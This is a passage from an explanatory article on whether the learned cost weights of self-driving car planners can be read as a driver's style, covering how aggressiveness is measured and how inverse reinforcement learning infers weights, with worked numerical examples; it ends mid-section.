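# Reading Driving Style from the Learned Weights of Self-Driving Planners

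## Planners, cost weights and the claim that weights reveal style

In a self-driving car, the planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Sensors and perception software first locate the road and the vehicles on it, and a prediction module estimates where those vehicles will go. Many planners then generate possible paths, score each one by adding up its drawbacks, such as delay, discomfort and closeness to other cars, and pick the path with the lowest score. The planner multiplies each drawback by a weight before adding it to the score. Engineers can set the weights by hand or have a program learn them from recordings of human driving.

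Each weight applies to a cost term with a plain name, so researchers often read a set of weights as a description of the driver. They take a low weight on safety as a sign of an aggressive driver and a high weight on smoothness as a sign of a gentle one. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) state the general claim in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*: "The relative weighting of individual cost terms determines the resulting driving style." This claim rests on four premises, which require a few definitions to state.

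### A left turn as a sum

In an unprotected left turn, a car has a green light but no green arrow and must cross through a gap in oncoming traffic, which has the right of way. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, assigns this turn the highest safety load. The car must judge the gap, keep clear of people on the crosswalks and stay stable through the turn, while obeying the signal and the rules of priority.

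Human drivers differ in the gaps they accept. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 observations in which 15% of the accepted gaps lasted at most 4.1 seconds, half at most 6 seconds, and 80% at most 8.6 seconds.

Suppose, with invented but similar numbers, that three gaps are on their way. One of 4 seconds opens now, one of 6 seconds opens in 5 seconds, and one of 9 seconds opens in 17 seconds. Each gap gives the planner one candidate path, meaning a full course of positions and speeds from the stop line to the far side. For every candidate the planner computes a few features, which are numbers that sum up the path. Three will do here:

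- delay, in seconds of waiting
- discomfort, as the peak acceleration in metres per second squared (a short gap demands a brisk start)
- closeness, as the number of seconds by which the gap falls short of ten

The cost function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results: C = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃, or in general C = Σ wₖfₖ, where fₖ is the value of feature k and wₖ is its weight. In the table, the weights on delay and discomfort stay at 1, and only the weight on closeness changes.

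| Candidate path | Delay | Discomfort | Closeness | Cost at closeness weight 1 | Cost at weight 3 | Cost at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4-second gap | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 33 |
| Wait for the 6-second gap | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 19 | 27 |
| Wait for the 9-second gap | 17 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 21 | 23 |

With a closeness weight of 1, the car goes immediately. At 3 it waits for the 6-second gap, and at 5 it lets that gap pass too. The road and traffic are the same in all three cases. An onlooker would probably call the car bold at a weight of 1 and cautious at 5, which is the intuition behind reading driving style from weights.

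The number 3 means little by itself, though. Doubling all three weights doubles every cost but doesn't change the ranking, so only the ratios between weights matter. The weights also depend on the units. If the planner had counted delay in minutes, the delay weight would have to be 60 to have the same effect.

### Planners of this kind

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, describe sampling candidate paths and selecting the one with the lowest cost as a widely accepted method. The number of candidates varies widely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, generate about 10 to 30, each five seconds long, by combining ten target speeds with up to three lane choices. They score each path on seven features: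 how far its speed departs from the speed limit, peak acceleration, peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), peak sideways acceleration, headway to the car in front, sideways distance to other cars, and predicted collisions. They chose a plain weighted sum for the cost so that people could interpret it.

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen (2019) used 12 features and an average of about 4,000 candidates per planning cycle. One feature discourages the car from creeping forward when a full stop would be better. They use a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, and they too hold that its weights directly influence driving style.

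Some planners don't choose from a list of candidates. The planner in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single rough path and adjusts it step by step to lower the cost. Its cost function multiplies each term by its weight and then squares the result, so doubling a weight quadruples what that term adds to the cost of a given path. A reader who interpreted these weights like those in the left-turn table would misjudge how much they differ.

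A worked set of styles comes from Gao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *StyleVLA*, who tuned the six weights of an existing planner by hand to make it drive in five modes. Four of the weights, for three of the modes, were:

| Mode | Jerk forwards | Departure from desired speed | Distance to obstacles | Risk from hidden road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Sporty | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
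| Safety | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 8.0 |

A planner's weights have to be interpreted together, if they can be interpreted at all. The Sporty mode is sporty because of its low jerk weight and high speed weight. Both of its safety weights are higher than the Comfort mode's, so treating a low safety weight as a sign of aggression would rank Comfort as the more aggressive mode.

Gao and colleagues also started with a driving style and chose weights to produce it. The claim that weights reveal style requires the reverse, inferring a driver's style from weights that a program has learned. Being able to choose weights that produce a style does not show that this inference is valid.

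### Cost weights, network parameters and black boxes

In machine learning, "weight" also usually means the strength of a connection inside a neural network. This section calls those strengths network parameters to distinguish them from cost weights. *StyleVLA* uses both. The planner with six cost weights produced the example drives, which Gao and colleagues then used to train a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs a driving path. The model has about four billion parameters, none of which is labelled with a quantity such as jerk or distance to obstacles.

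Cost weights and neural network parameters are often part of the same system. In the differentiable planner of Huang and colleagues, a neural network predicts how the surrounding traffic will move, and the planner computes part of its cost from those predictions. Training adjusts the cost weights and the network parameters together to reduce the gap between the planned path and the human one. The cost weights remain few and named, but some of the features they multiply depend on the network's predictions.

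A black-box model produces its path directly from a neural network, so it has no readable cost function. Huang and colleagues tested a design in between, replacing the weighted sum in their candidate-scoring planner with a neural network that scores each candidate. The network did about as well as the weighted sum, but they judged it harder to interpret. One of the three top-scoring candidates matched the human's path in 68.6% of test scenes with the network and in 69.9% with the weighted sum. Another network, which output a target speed and a lane choice without scoring any candidates, did clearly worse. Its paths ended on average 5.66 metres from the human's, against 2.78 metres for the best of the weighted sum's top three.

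Readability does not seem to have worsened planning in that comparison, but it sometimes does. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) says that cost-based planners provide an interpretable link between perception and action that engineers can inspect and repair. It adds that planners which learn a cost for every spot on a map around the car have often planned worse than networks that output the path directly. People who want to explain the behaviour of such networks turn to post-hoc explanation, which is either a separate analysis made after training or a text that the model outputs alongside its action.

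### Who wants to read the weights

Engineers want cost weights that can be learned and read because tuning a planner is slow. Fan, Xia and colleagues at Baidu reported in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that a team needs thousands of driving scenarios or more to judge a single set of parameters, and that fixing one kind of scene often means further tuning for the next. Learning the weights reduces this work. In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber tuned a planner's cost weights from a limited number of recorded expert drives. Readable weights help with diagnosis, since an engineer whose car jolts its passengers knows which weight to check first.

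Martinez-Baselga and colleagues extend this to passengers. A passenger says "I am feeling dizzy", a language model proposes new weights, and the passenger approves a plain-language description of the change before the car applies it. The language model works from a short guide to what each weight does. For example, a higher penalty on acceleration and braking makes the ride smoother but less reactive. For all these purposes, a weight only has to adjust how the car drives, and it doesn't have to describe any real person accurately.

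Traffic researchers go further and treat the weights as measurements of a person. In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) learned weights for individual human drivers at intersections without signals and concluded that these "effectively capture variations in driver aggressiveness and preferences". Aggressiveness is a contested quality, which others measure by questionnaire, from motion data or through observers' ratings.

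Safety assessors have a third interest, which is to know what a system trades off. In the left-turn table, a closeness weight of 3 means that one extra second of gap is worth three seconds of waiting. A regulator could debate that figure without watching the car drive. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), which attaches its weights to the people a manoeuvre affects, also argues for explicit numbers because they let others examine a trade-off. It cautions, too, that changing the weights may not change the decision. This is true of the left turn, where any closeness weight between 2 and about 3.7 sends the car into the 6-second gap.

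Regulators have so far concentrated on behaviour. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, under an audited safety management system. Regulators have also asked about style. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the US road safety agency asked Tesla for information about "Mad Max", a driver assistance mode that runs at higher speeds than the others.

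### The four premises

If a program learns a closeness weight of 1 for one driver and 5 for another, a researcher might conclude that the driver with the lower weight is more aggressive. That conclusion follows only if four things are true.

1. The cost function really decides what the car does. In many planners it shares the decision with fixed rules. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a planner that filters out unsafe paths before it weighs progress, comfort and time to collision. In the simulated left turns of *RADIUS* (2023), the car completed the turn sooner when the experimenters raised the collision risk it could accept, a limit that is not a weight at all. Now add to the left-turn scene a ban on gaps under 5 seconds, the limit that *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* set for its own simulated car. The 4-second gap drops out,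 and cutting the closeness weight from 3 to 1 no longer changes anything. With a human at the wheel the premise is bolder still, since it supposes that the person drives as if minimising this particular sum. If that is wrong, the weights describe a formula and not the driving.

2. The data single out the weights. A recording contains the path that a driver took and never the weights behind it. Suppose the driver took the 4-second gap. A closeness weight of 1 explains that, with the other weights at 1. So does a closeness weight of 3 combined with a delay weight of 2, which gives costs of 21, 24 and 38. The first set of weights suggests someone who cares little about closeness, the other someone in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues note the general problem, that many reward functions may lead to the same best course of action. Where the recordings cannot decide between them, the number that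 comes out owes something to the learning method, and a researcher may mistake that for a trait of the driver.

3. A driver's weights stay much the same across situations. Driving style means a habitual way of driving, as opposed to what one situation forces on the driver. If the same person has a closeness weight of 1 on the way to work and 5 on a Sunday outing, then the number describes the trip. The Volkswagen group trained separate reward functions for straight and for curvy stretches of road, because they expected each kind of road to favour its own weights. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves open which of the two sets would count as the driver's style.

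4. People recognise the difference in weights as a difference in style. "Aggressive" is a word that passengers and other road users apply to what they feel and see, and a large difference in weights can produce a small difference in motion. The Comfort mode in *StyleVLA* has more than three times the jerk weight of the Sporty mode. Yet the average jerk in the drives that Gao and colleagues kept for training was 0.73 metres per second cubed in Comfort and 0.78 in Sporty, and they had already discarded drives whose motion did not clearly reflect the intended style. In dense traffic, they observe, the two modes can behave identically. If nobody in or around the car can tell two sets of weights apart, calling one of them aggressive only gives the number a second name.

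## What driving style and aggressiveness mean and how they are measured

To judge whether a weight indicates an aggressive driver, a researcher needs a definition of "aggressive" that does not depend on that weight. Psychologists have worked on this since at least 1930, when Weiss and Lauer had observers in the car rate drivers on 44 behaviours, from braking to use of the mirror. In *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 100 works and found nine definitions of driving style. They settled on a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers. Under this definition, tailgating is part of a driver's style if it happens on most trips, but not if it happens once.

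### Skill, mood and situation

Driving style is how a person usually drives, as distinct from skill, which is what they are able to do. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) treats the two as independent, whereas Sagberg and colleagues think that skill partly shapes style. Skill and style are hard to tell apart in recorded driving. For example, novices tend to look at the road just ahead of the car, so they may notice a queue late and brake hard, which would look much like impatience in the data.

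Temporary moods change how people drive. Researchers at the University of Warwick asked people to recall angry memories while driving a simulator. According to Science 2.0's *What Aggressive Driving Means For Automated Cars* (2023), these people drove 5 km/h faster on average than a control group and made more mistakes, such as changing lanes without indicating. A program that learned weights from those drives would have captured the effects of anger as well as the drivers' usual habits.

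Sagberg and colleagues exclude behaviour that depends only on the road and traffic, but they allow one driver to have different styles in different conditions if each is habitual. Their definition is looser than the premise of stable weights. Weights that differ between straight and curvy roads could still describe a style if they differ in the same way every week.

### Two kinds of aggression

Road safety researchers have probably studied aggressive driving more than any other style, but they do not agree on what it is. Sagberg and colleagues adopt the traffic psychologist David Shinar's distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression. Hostile aggression, such as verbal abuse, rude gestures or honking at someone for a mistake, is aimed at other people and doesn't speed up the trip. Instrumental aggression, such as speeding, tailgating, weaving or running red lights, gets the driver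 there sooner. Neither is quite the same as selfishness, which some planning researchers measure as social value orientation, the importance a driver gives to other people's outcomes.

A planner's cost function has no feature for rude gestures, so a low closeness weight could at most indicate instrumental aggression. Even then, we can't infer the motive from the weight, because a driver may tailgate to punish the driver ahead, to hurry them along, or from inattention.

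### Questionnaires

A standard way to measure driving style is to ask drivers about it. *The multidimensional driving style inventory* (Taubman-Ben-Ari, Mikulincer and Gillath, 2004) introduced a questionnaire in which drivers rate 44 statements on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, identified eight styles: dissociative (easily distracted), anxious, risky, angry, high-velocity, distress-reduction, patient and careful. The scores were associated with personality measures such as impulsive sensation seeking and the need for control.

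Of the eight styles, the angry style comes closest to aggressiveness. But Sagberg and colleagues observe that most questionnaires on aggressive driving mainly capture hostile aggression, the kind least visible in a recorded path. They also doubt that the anxious and distress-reduction scales measure driving at all, since these describe emotional states. The eight styles are not entirely stable either. *Measuring driving styles* (2015) tested the inventory on 364 people in the Netherlands and Belgium and found only five of the styles again. Risky and high-velocity driving were among the three missing.

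A driver's label also depends on how the answers are scored. Haselberger and colleagues gave 62 German drivers a six-style version of the questionnaire and first assigned each person the style with the highest score. This labelled 87% of them careful, which did not match the impressions of the co-pilots who had ridden with them. When the researchers instead scored each person relative to the group average, all six styles appeared. With this method, a driver labelled angry in one study could get a different label for the same answers in a group of angrier drivers.

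### Motion data

Researchers can also compute style from recordings of the car and its surroundings. The usual quantities are:

- Time headway, h = d/v, where d is the gap to the car in front and v is the driver's own speed. Driving instructors commonly teach two seconds.
- Time to collision, TTC = d/(v − v₁), where v₁ is the speed of the car in front. It has a value only while the gap is shrinking. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, a dataset of driving scenes with style labels, accept values down to 0.8 seconds when they score a planner told to drive aggressively, 1.0 for normal driving and 1.2 for conservative driving.
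- Acceleration, a = dv/dt. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, count anything above 1.46 metres per second squared as high. For sideways acceleration, Haselberger and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary drivers avoid more than 4 at speeds over 50 km/h.
- Jerk, j = da/dt, which researchers summarise as a peak, an average or the share of time above a chosen limit.
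- Lane-change rate, n/L, the number of lane changes per kilometre. A single cut-off would make little sense, because the rate also depends on the traffic and the number of lanes.

Thresholds are less settled than the formulas. Sagberg and colleagues, for example, define their tailgating indicator as the percentage of driving with a headway below X seconds but do not specify X.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the threshold. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, has a headway of one second, half of what instructors teach. But the gap isn't shrinking, so the time to collision is undefined and the driver passes that test. If the car in front slows to 25 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds, still far above any of the StyleDrive limits.

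Jerk is harder to interpret than headway. Sagberg and colleagues note that jerky driving may come from aggression, hurry, inattention or simply a learned way of using the pedals, whereas extreme tailgating seems a fairly strong sign of hostility or impatience. Harshness and closeness also don't have to rise together. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored them separately for six blends of planners. Harshness (acceleration, braking and jerk) ranged from 1.04 to 2.94, while closeness (headway, time to collision and gaps) ranged only from 2.12 to 2.35, though the test scenes were mostly open roads, which leave closeness little room to vary. One version of the style score in *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) ignores other cars and uses only the car's own motion to compute one number for forward "aggressiveness" and one for sideways.

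A program learns cost weights from the same kind of recording used to measure headway. If a driver keeps short gaps, the program will tend to learn a low cost weight on closeness, so a match between that weight and the driver's headway confirms very little. An independent check has to come from a questionnaire or from people who watch the driving.

### Observers

An observer can take the situation into account and may be able to tell a firm driver from an angry one. In an Austrian study that Sagberg and colleagues summarise, trained observers rated drivers on 51 stretches of a fixed route, and the ratings for speeding and for following too closely correlated with the drivers' accident records at 0.35 and 0.33. Partners, who know the driver well, can also act as observers. In *Couple similarity for driving style*, 413 couples completed the multidimensional inventory, and people's self-reports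 correlated significantly with their partners' reports on them.

Both arrangements can introduce bias. Drivers may be more cautious when they know someone is watching, as Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. A partner has probably heard the driver's opinion of their own driving many times.

### How far the measures agree

A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16%. Sagberg and colleagues collected these results from earlier studies:

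| What drivers reported about themselves | What researchers compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Observer in the car | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Calmness | Observer in the car | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| Carefulness | Observer in the car | 0.38 |
| Driving errors of various kinds | Expert observer in the car | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Impatience | Close following in an instrumented car | 0.66 |
| Traffic violations | Speed in a simulator | 0.38 to 0.48 |
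| Anger and hostility | Speed in a simulator | 0.32 |
| Anger and hostility | Size of gap accepted when overtaking, in a simulator | −0.20 |

Drivers seem to know fairly well how fast they drive. Anger, the scale closest to aggressiveness, accounts for about 10% of the variation in speed and 4% of the variation in accepted gaps. Impatience accounts for much more, which suggests that a questionnaire about impatience may match a closeness weight better than one about anger.

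Researchers disagree about how well self-reports reflect actual driving. *The value of self-report measures as indicators of driving behaviors* (2016) compared the inventory scores of 151 young drivers with data from recorders in their cars. Higher scores for risky and hostile driving were associated with more risky driving, while higher scores for anxious and careful driving were associated with less. The paper concludes that self-reports are reliable. Bailey and Wundersitz (2019), in *The relationship between self-reported and actual driving-related behaviours*, reviewed twenty studies and found the relationship inconsistent. This may be partly because researchers often compare unlike things, such as general anger with speed on one road. Kaye, Lewis and Freeman (2018), in *Comparison of self-report and objective measures of driving behaviour and road safety*, call for more studies that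 compare "like with like".

The study by Haselberger and colleagues found that the link between style scores and measured motion can be weak on a real road. Their 62 drivers followed the same 72-kilometre route, and the researchers calculated 1,080 correlations between six style scores and 180 measures of motion on rural roads. Only 31 were significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would produce about 11. The strongest correlations were between the risky score and forward acceleration, at up to 0.47. The angry score had only one significant correlation (−0.33), and unexpectedly, angrier drivers appeared to corner less hard while braking. However, the analysis left out lane changes and moments with oncoming traffic, so anger at other road users had few chances to show.

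Correlations of this size are useful for comparing groups of drivers but too small to classify one person with any confidence. Readers could easily use a single driver's weight to classify that driver anyway.

### How datasets get their labels

Machine-learning researchers need labels for thousands of scenes and can't send each driver a questionnaire. *StyleDrive* contains nearly 30,000 scenes from Singapore and the United States, drawn from an existing dataset with more than 16 drivers. It labels short clips, rather than drivers, as "aggressive", "normal" or "conservative", so its definition of style doesn't include a driver's habits.

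To label the clips, Hao and colleagues first used detailed maps to sort them into eleven types of scene, such as lane following, merging and crosswalks. A vision-language model, which takes in video and answers questions in text, added context such as whether there was a car in front. The researchers then assigned each clip a style using rules based on speed, acceleration and distance to other cars, with thresholds set from the distribution of these values within each type of scene. Separately, the vision-language model chose a style from the video, context and motion data, prompted with questions such as whether the car was merging assertively or yielding.

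One label is roughly a measure of motion and the other the judgment of an artificial observer, but they are not independent because the model also received the motion data. The researchers inspected examples by hand to check whether the two agreed. Both sources often detected aggressive driving, but the model tended to confuse conservative with normal driving at low speeds. The researchers therefore labelled a clip aggressive if either source did, conservative only if both did, and normal otherwise. People reviewed the edge cases. Accepting an aggressive label from either source catches more aggressive driving but also causes more false alarms. If each source independently mislabelled 5% of calm clips as aggressive, the combined label would mislabel nearly 10%.

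The share of aggressive clips ranges from zero in car parks to 10.8% in lane following, 32.4% in lane changes, and 37.3% on the internal roads of sites such as hotels and hospitals. Some of this variation may be real, but the same few drivers are unlikely to change their style this much between settings.

As evidence for the labels, Hao and colleagues report that planners drove more like the recorded humans when given the label as an input. For the best planner, the average distance from the human path fell from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. Much of that gain could be unrelated to style, because the rules compute the label from the recorded motion, so the label contains information about the path the planner has to reproduce.

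Zheng and colleagues tested the labels more strictly by measuring how much of the variation between human drives they explained. The labels explained 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration, 1.2% in peak braking and 8.8% in average speed. Sorting the same drives by speed alone explained 38 to 40% of the variation in peak acceleration and braking. The clips labelled conservative had a median speed of 0.45 metres per second, and in 77.5% of them the car was nearly stationary. One of the StyleDrive rules helps explain this. Near a crosswalk, it counts an average speed below about 2 metres per second as conservative regardless of anything else, so a car waiting there at a red light would be labelled conservative.

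After Zheng and colleagues accounted for the type of scene, the label explained a further 3.7% of the variation in harshness and none in closeness. They were promoting a rival method, for which the equivalent figure on harshness was 23.2%. That figure compares 16 "drivers", nearly all of them software planners, so it doesn't show that people differ by as much. The result for the labels comes from human drives and counts against the labels even without the comparison.

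Other researchers group drivers first and name the groups afterwards. Sheng and colleagues sorted 42 drivers into four clusters and described the one that preferred high speed and short distances as "confident", though another team might have called it "aggressive". For a simulation, they also chose their own percentages to define driver intentions. An "aggressive" car brakes 40% of the time, accelerates 40% and holds its speed 20%, while the figures for a "hesitating" car are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the two differ only in how often they change speed.

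### Four hard cases

The measures give the most clearly different results in ordinary situations where people might disagree about whether a driver is aggressive. The table shows whether each of four drivers would probably count as aggressive under each measure, assuming that all four are even-tempered and don't usually rush.

| Driver | Anger questionnaire | Speed | Acceleration and jerk | Headway and time to collision | Observer | StyleDrive rules |
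|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast on an empty road | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on the passenger | Yes |
| Merges firmly and keeps traffic moving | No | No | Yes | Possibly, for a moment | Probably not | Yes |
| Drives timidly and makes others brake | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is late today | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Headway and time to collision are undefined on an empty road because there is no car in front. The StyleDrive rules then use the car's own motion, and a speed far above the usual range is enough for the "aggressive" label. Speeding to arrive sooner is instrumental aggression in Shinar's sense, even with no other road users present. Driving on an empty road also provides no evidence for learning the driver's closeness weight, however the driver would behave in traffic.

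A driver who joins a busy road has to reach the speed of the traffic. The StyleDrive rules for merging count rising speed with other vehicles present as aggressive, so they can classify competent merging as aggressive. Sagberg and colleagues cite a simulator study whose researchers assumed instead that merging slowly is the more dangerous choice. The Warwick definition requires that a driver intentionally endanger others, so it would not classify this driver as aggressive.

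The timid driver does not stand out on any measure, because the driver behind does the hard braking. If a researcher records the car behind, its sharp deceleration and short headway may make its driver look like the aggressive one. A cost function learned from the timid driver's path would probably have a high closeness weight, which a reader would take as a sign of consideration for others.

Sagberg and colleagues define driving style by habit, so someone who drives aggressively only because they are late today does not have an aggressive style. That driver still looks aggressive to observers and in data from the car's instruments. Only the questionnaire avoids this mistake, because it covers habits. Recordings could correct it if they covered many trips by the same person, but a StyleDrive clip lasts seconds.

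## How weights are learned from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods start with a recorded path and infer a cost function that would explain it. Control theorists call a close relative inverse optimal control. The simplest approach looks for weights that give the recorded path the lowest cost of any available path. However, a driver may take a gap one day and let the same gap pass the next, and both choices can have the lowest cost only if the weights make their costs exactly equal. Most methods for driving therefore assume that drivers choose partly at random, with a preference for low-cost paths.

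### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption precise by giving every path a probability:

P(path) = exp(−w·f) / Z

Here w·f is the path's cost, the weighted sum of its features. Z is the sum of exp(−w·f) over all the paths the driver could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths of equal cost are equally likely, and a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. The name comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Many distributions would reproduce the driver's average delay and average closeness, but this one has the highest entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

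Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The logarithm of the probability is −w·f − log Z, and its gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the recordings, is simple:

gradient = features the model expects on average − features observed on average

The program raises the delay weight if the model predicts more delay than the driver tolerates, and lowers the closeness weight if the model predicts less closeness than the driver accepts. It adjusts the weights a little at a time, recalculating the model's averages after each change, and stops when they match the driver's.

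Suppose a driver meets the same gap at the same junction every day. Waiting has the features (delay, closeness) = (2, 0), going has (0, 1), and the driver goes 80% of the time. The observed averages are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for delay and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for closeness. With both weights at zero the model is indifferent between the options and expects (1, 0.5), so the gradient is (0.6, −0.3). If the program moves by half the gradient each time, the fit proceeds like this:

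| Step | Delay weight | Closeness weight | Predicted share of going | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | (0.60, −0.30) |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 68% | (0.24, −0.12) |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 74% | (0.12, −0.06) |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.24 | 77% | (0.06, −0.03) |
| Limit | 0.55 | −0.28 | 80% | (0, 0) |

A negative closeness weight lowers the cost of being near other cars. Taken literally, it would imply that the driver likes closeness, which nothing in the recording supports. The predicted share of going depends only on the difference between the two costs, 2w₁ − w₂, and any weights that make this difference about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) predict 80%. The weights (1.19, 1) do so too, and they describe a driver who dislikes closeness. The program ended at a negative weight because it started from zero and the gradient always pointed the same way. It would have ended near (1.15,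 0.92) if it had started at (1, 1).

Engineers add rules that settle such ties, though usually for other reasons. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the sum of the squared weights to prevent overfitting. With a light penalty, the example ends near (0.55, −0.28) from any starting point. Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow no negative weights, make the weights add up to 1, and choose the set with the smallest sum of squares if several do equally well. In the example, banning negative weights and choosing the smallest sum of squares gives (0.69, 0), which describes a driver who is indifferent to closeness. Also requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives (0.80, 0.20). The same recording of the same driver has now produced closeness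 weights of −0.28, 0, 0.20 and 0.92.

More varied recordings would narrow down the weights. At a second junction where waiting adds only 1 unit of delay, the weights (0.55, −0.28) would predict that the driver goes 70% of the time, and the weights (1.19, 1) would predict 55%. A few weeks of recordings there could be enough to distinguish the two pairs.

In the maximum-entropy model, larger weights overall describe a more consistent driver. Doubling every weight changes nothing for a planner that always takes the best-scoring path, but it changes this model's predictions. With weights of (1.19, 1), the model predicts that the driver goes 80% of the time. Doubling both weights raises that to 94%, and halving them lowers it to 67%. A low closeness weight could therefore come from a driver who doesn't mind closeness or from one whose choices vary a lot. A reader has to compare it with the same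 driver's other weights to find out which.

### Looking only near the recorded path

With two options, Z is a sum of two terms. But a real car can steer and accelerate in infinitely many ways, and the original method has to re-solve the planning problem each time the weights change. The computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the car and its surroundings.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided this by considering only small changes to the recorded path. They approximated the cost around that path by its slope and its curvature, after which Z has an exact formula. A simplified case with a single number shows how this works. Let a driver choose a headway of h seconds at a cost of c = w₁h + w₂/h, where the first term stands for delay and the second for closeness. Apart from a constant, the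 approximate log-probability of the recorded headway is

−(slope)² / (2 × curvature) + ½ log(curvature)

Weights score well if the slope is close to zero, so that no small change would have served the driver better, and if the curvature is high, so that small changes would have been clearly worse. The slope is w₁ − w₂/h², which is zero when w₂/w₁ = h². A driver who keeps a 1.5-second headway therefore gets a closeness weight 2.25 times the delay weight, and one who keeps a 1-second headway gets equal weights. The curvature determines the size of the weights, which is larger for a driver whose headway hardly varies.

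Levine and Koltun's method requires only that a path be better than similar paths. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. In a simulated navigation task where they knew the true reward, their method learned the right behaviour from such examples, while standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did not.

The drawback is that the method ignores the alternatives a driver rejected. In an unprotected left turn, it would test whether the driver could have improved the turn by setting off slightly sooner or accelerating slightly less. It would not explain why the driver took the 4-second gap instead of the 9-second one, since no small change turns one of those paths into the other. Yet an onlooker would call that choice bold. Weights learned this way describe how someone handles the car after making the main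 decision. The features also have to change smoothly, so a feature that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise is a poor fit.

Levine and Koltun tested a variant on 13-second simulated drives in three styles: an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear, and a tailgater. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h against the human's 158.2, and both spent 3.5 seconds within two car lengths behind other cars. The learned tailgater was less exact, averaging 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3, but it did follow closely. The variant learned a flexible curve from features to reward rather than a weighted sum, so it has no safety weight to look up. The researchers showed the styles as maps of the area around another car, with high reward in front of it for the aggressive driver and behind it for the tailgater. Someone could recognise the style from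 such a map.

### Comparing the human path with sampled paths

The other common way to handle Z is to generate a limited set of candidate paths and sum over only those. The gradient keeps the same form, with averages over the candidates instead of every possible path. This suits planners that already generate candidates.

Rosbach and colleagues built their learning method into such a planner. As a recorded drive played back, the planner generated thousands of candidate paths from the car's current position and stored their features. The program treated the candidates closest to the human's path as the demonstration and adjusted the weights to make them more probable. After each planning cycle, it put the car back on the recorded route. On separate test stretches, the researchers measured the average distance between the planner's chosen path and the human's. Learning reduced this distance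 by 73% on straight stretches and 43% on curvy ones when it started from random weights, and by 22% and 4% when it started from weights an expert had tuned.

These results show that the method can replace hand-tuning, which was its purpose. They reveal little about aggressiveness, because the researchers switched off the recognition of other road users and recorded only static surroundings. The 12 features include distance to kerbs and lane centres but not to other cars. The demonstrations were also the planner's approximations of the human's path. The planner discards low-reward candidates as it searches, so the starting weights affect which paths remain to serve as demonstrations. Demonstrations produced with the expert's weights were on average 7% closer to the recorded drive than those produced with random weights.

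Huang, Wu and Lv applied the same idea to individual drivers in a public dataset from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They cut each driver's passage into 50 overlapping five-second pieces, learned the weights from 35 and tested them on the other 15. For each piece they generated up to about 30 candidate trajectories, simulated how nearby cars would react, and computed features for speed, acceleration, jerk, headway in front and behind, collisions, and the braking forced on other cars.

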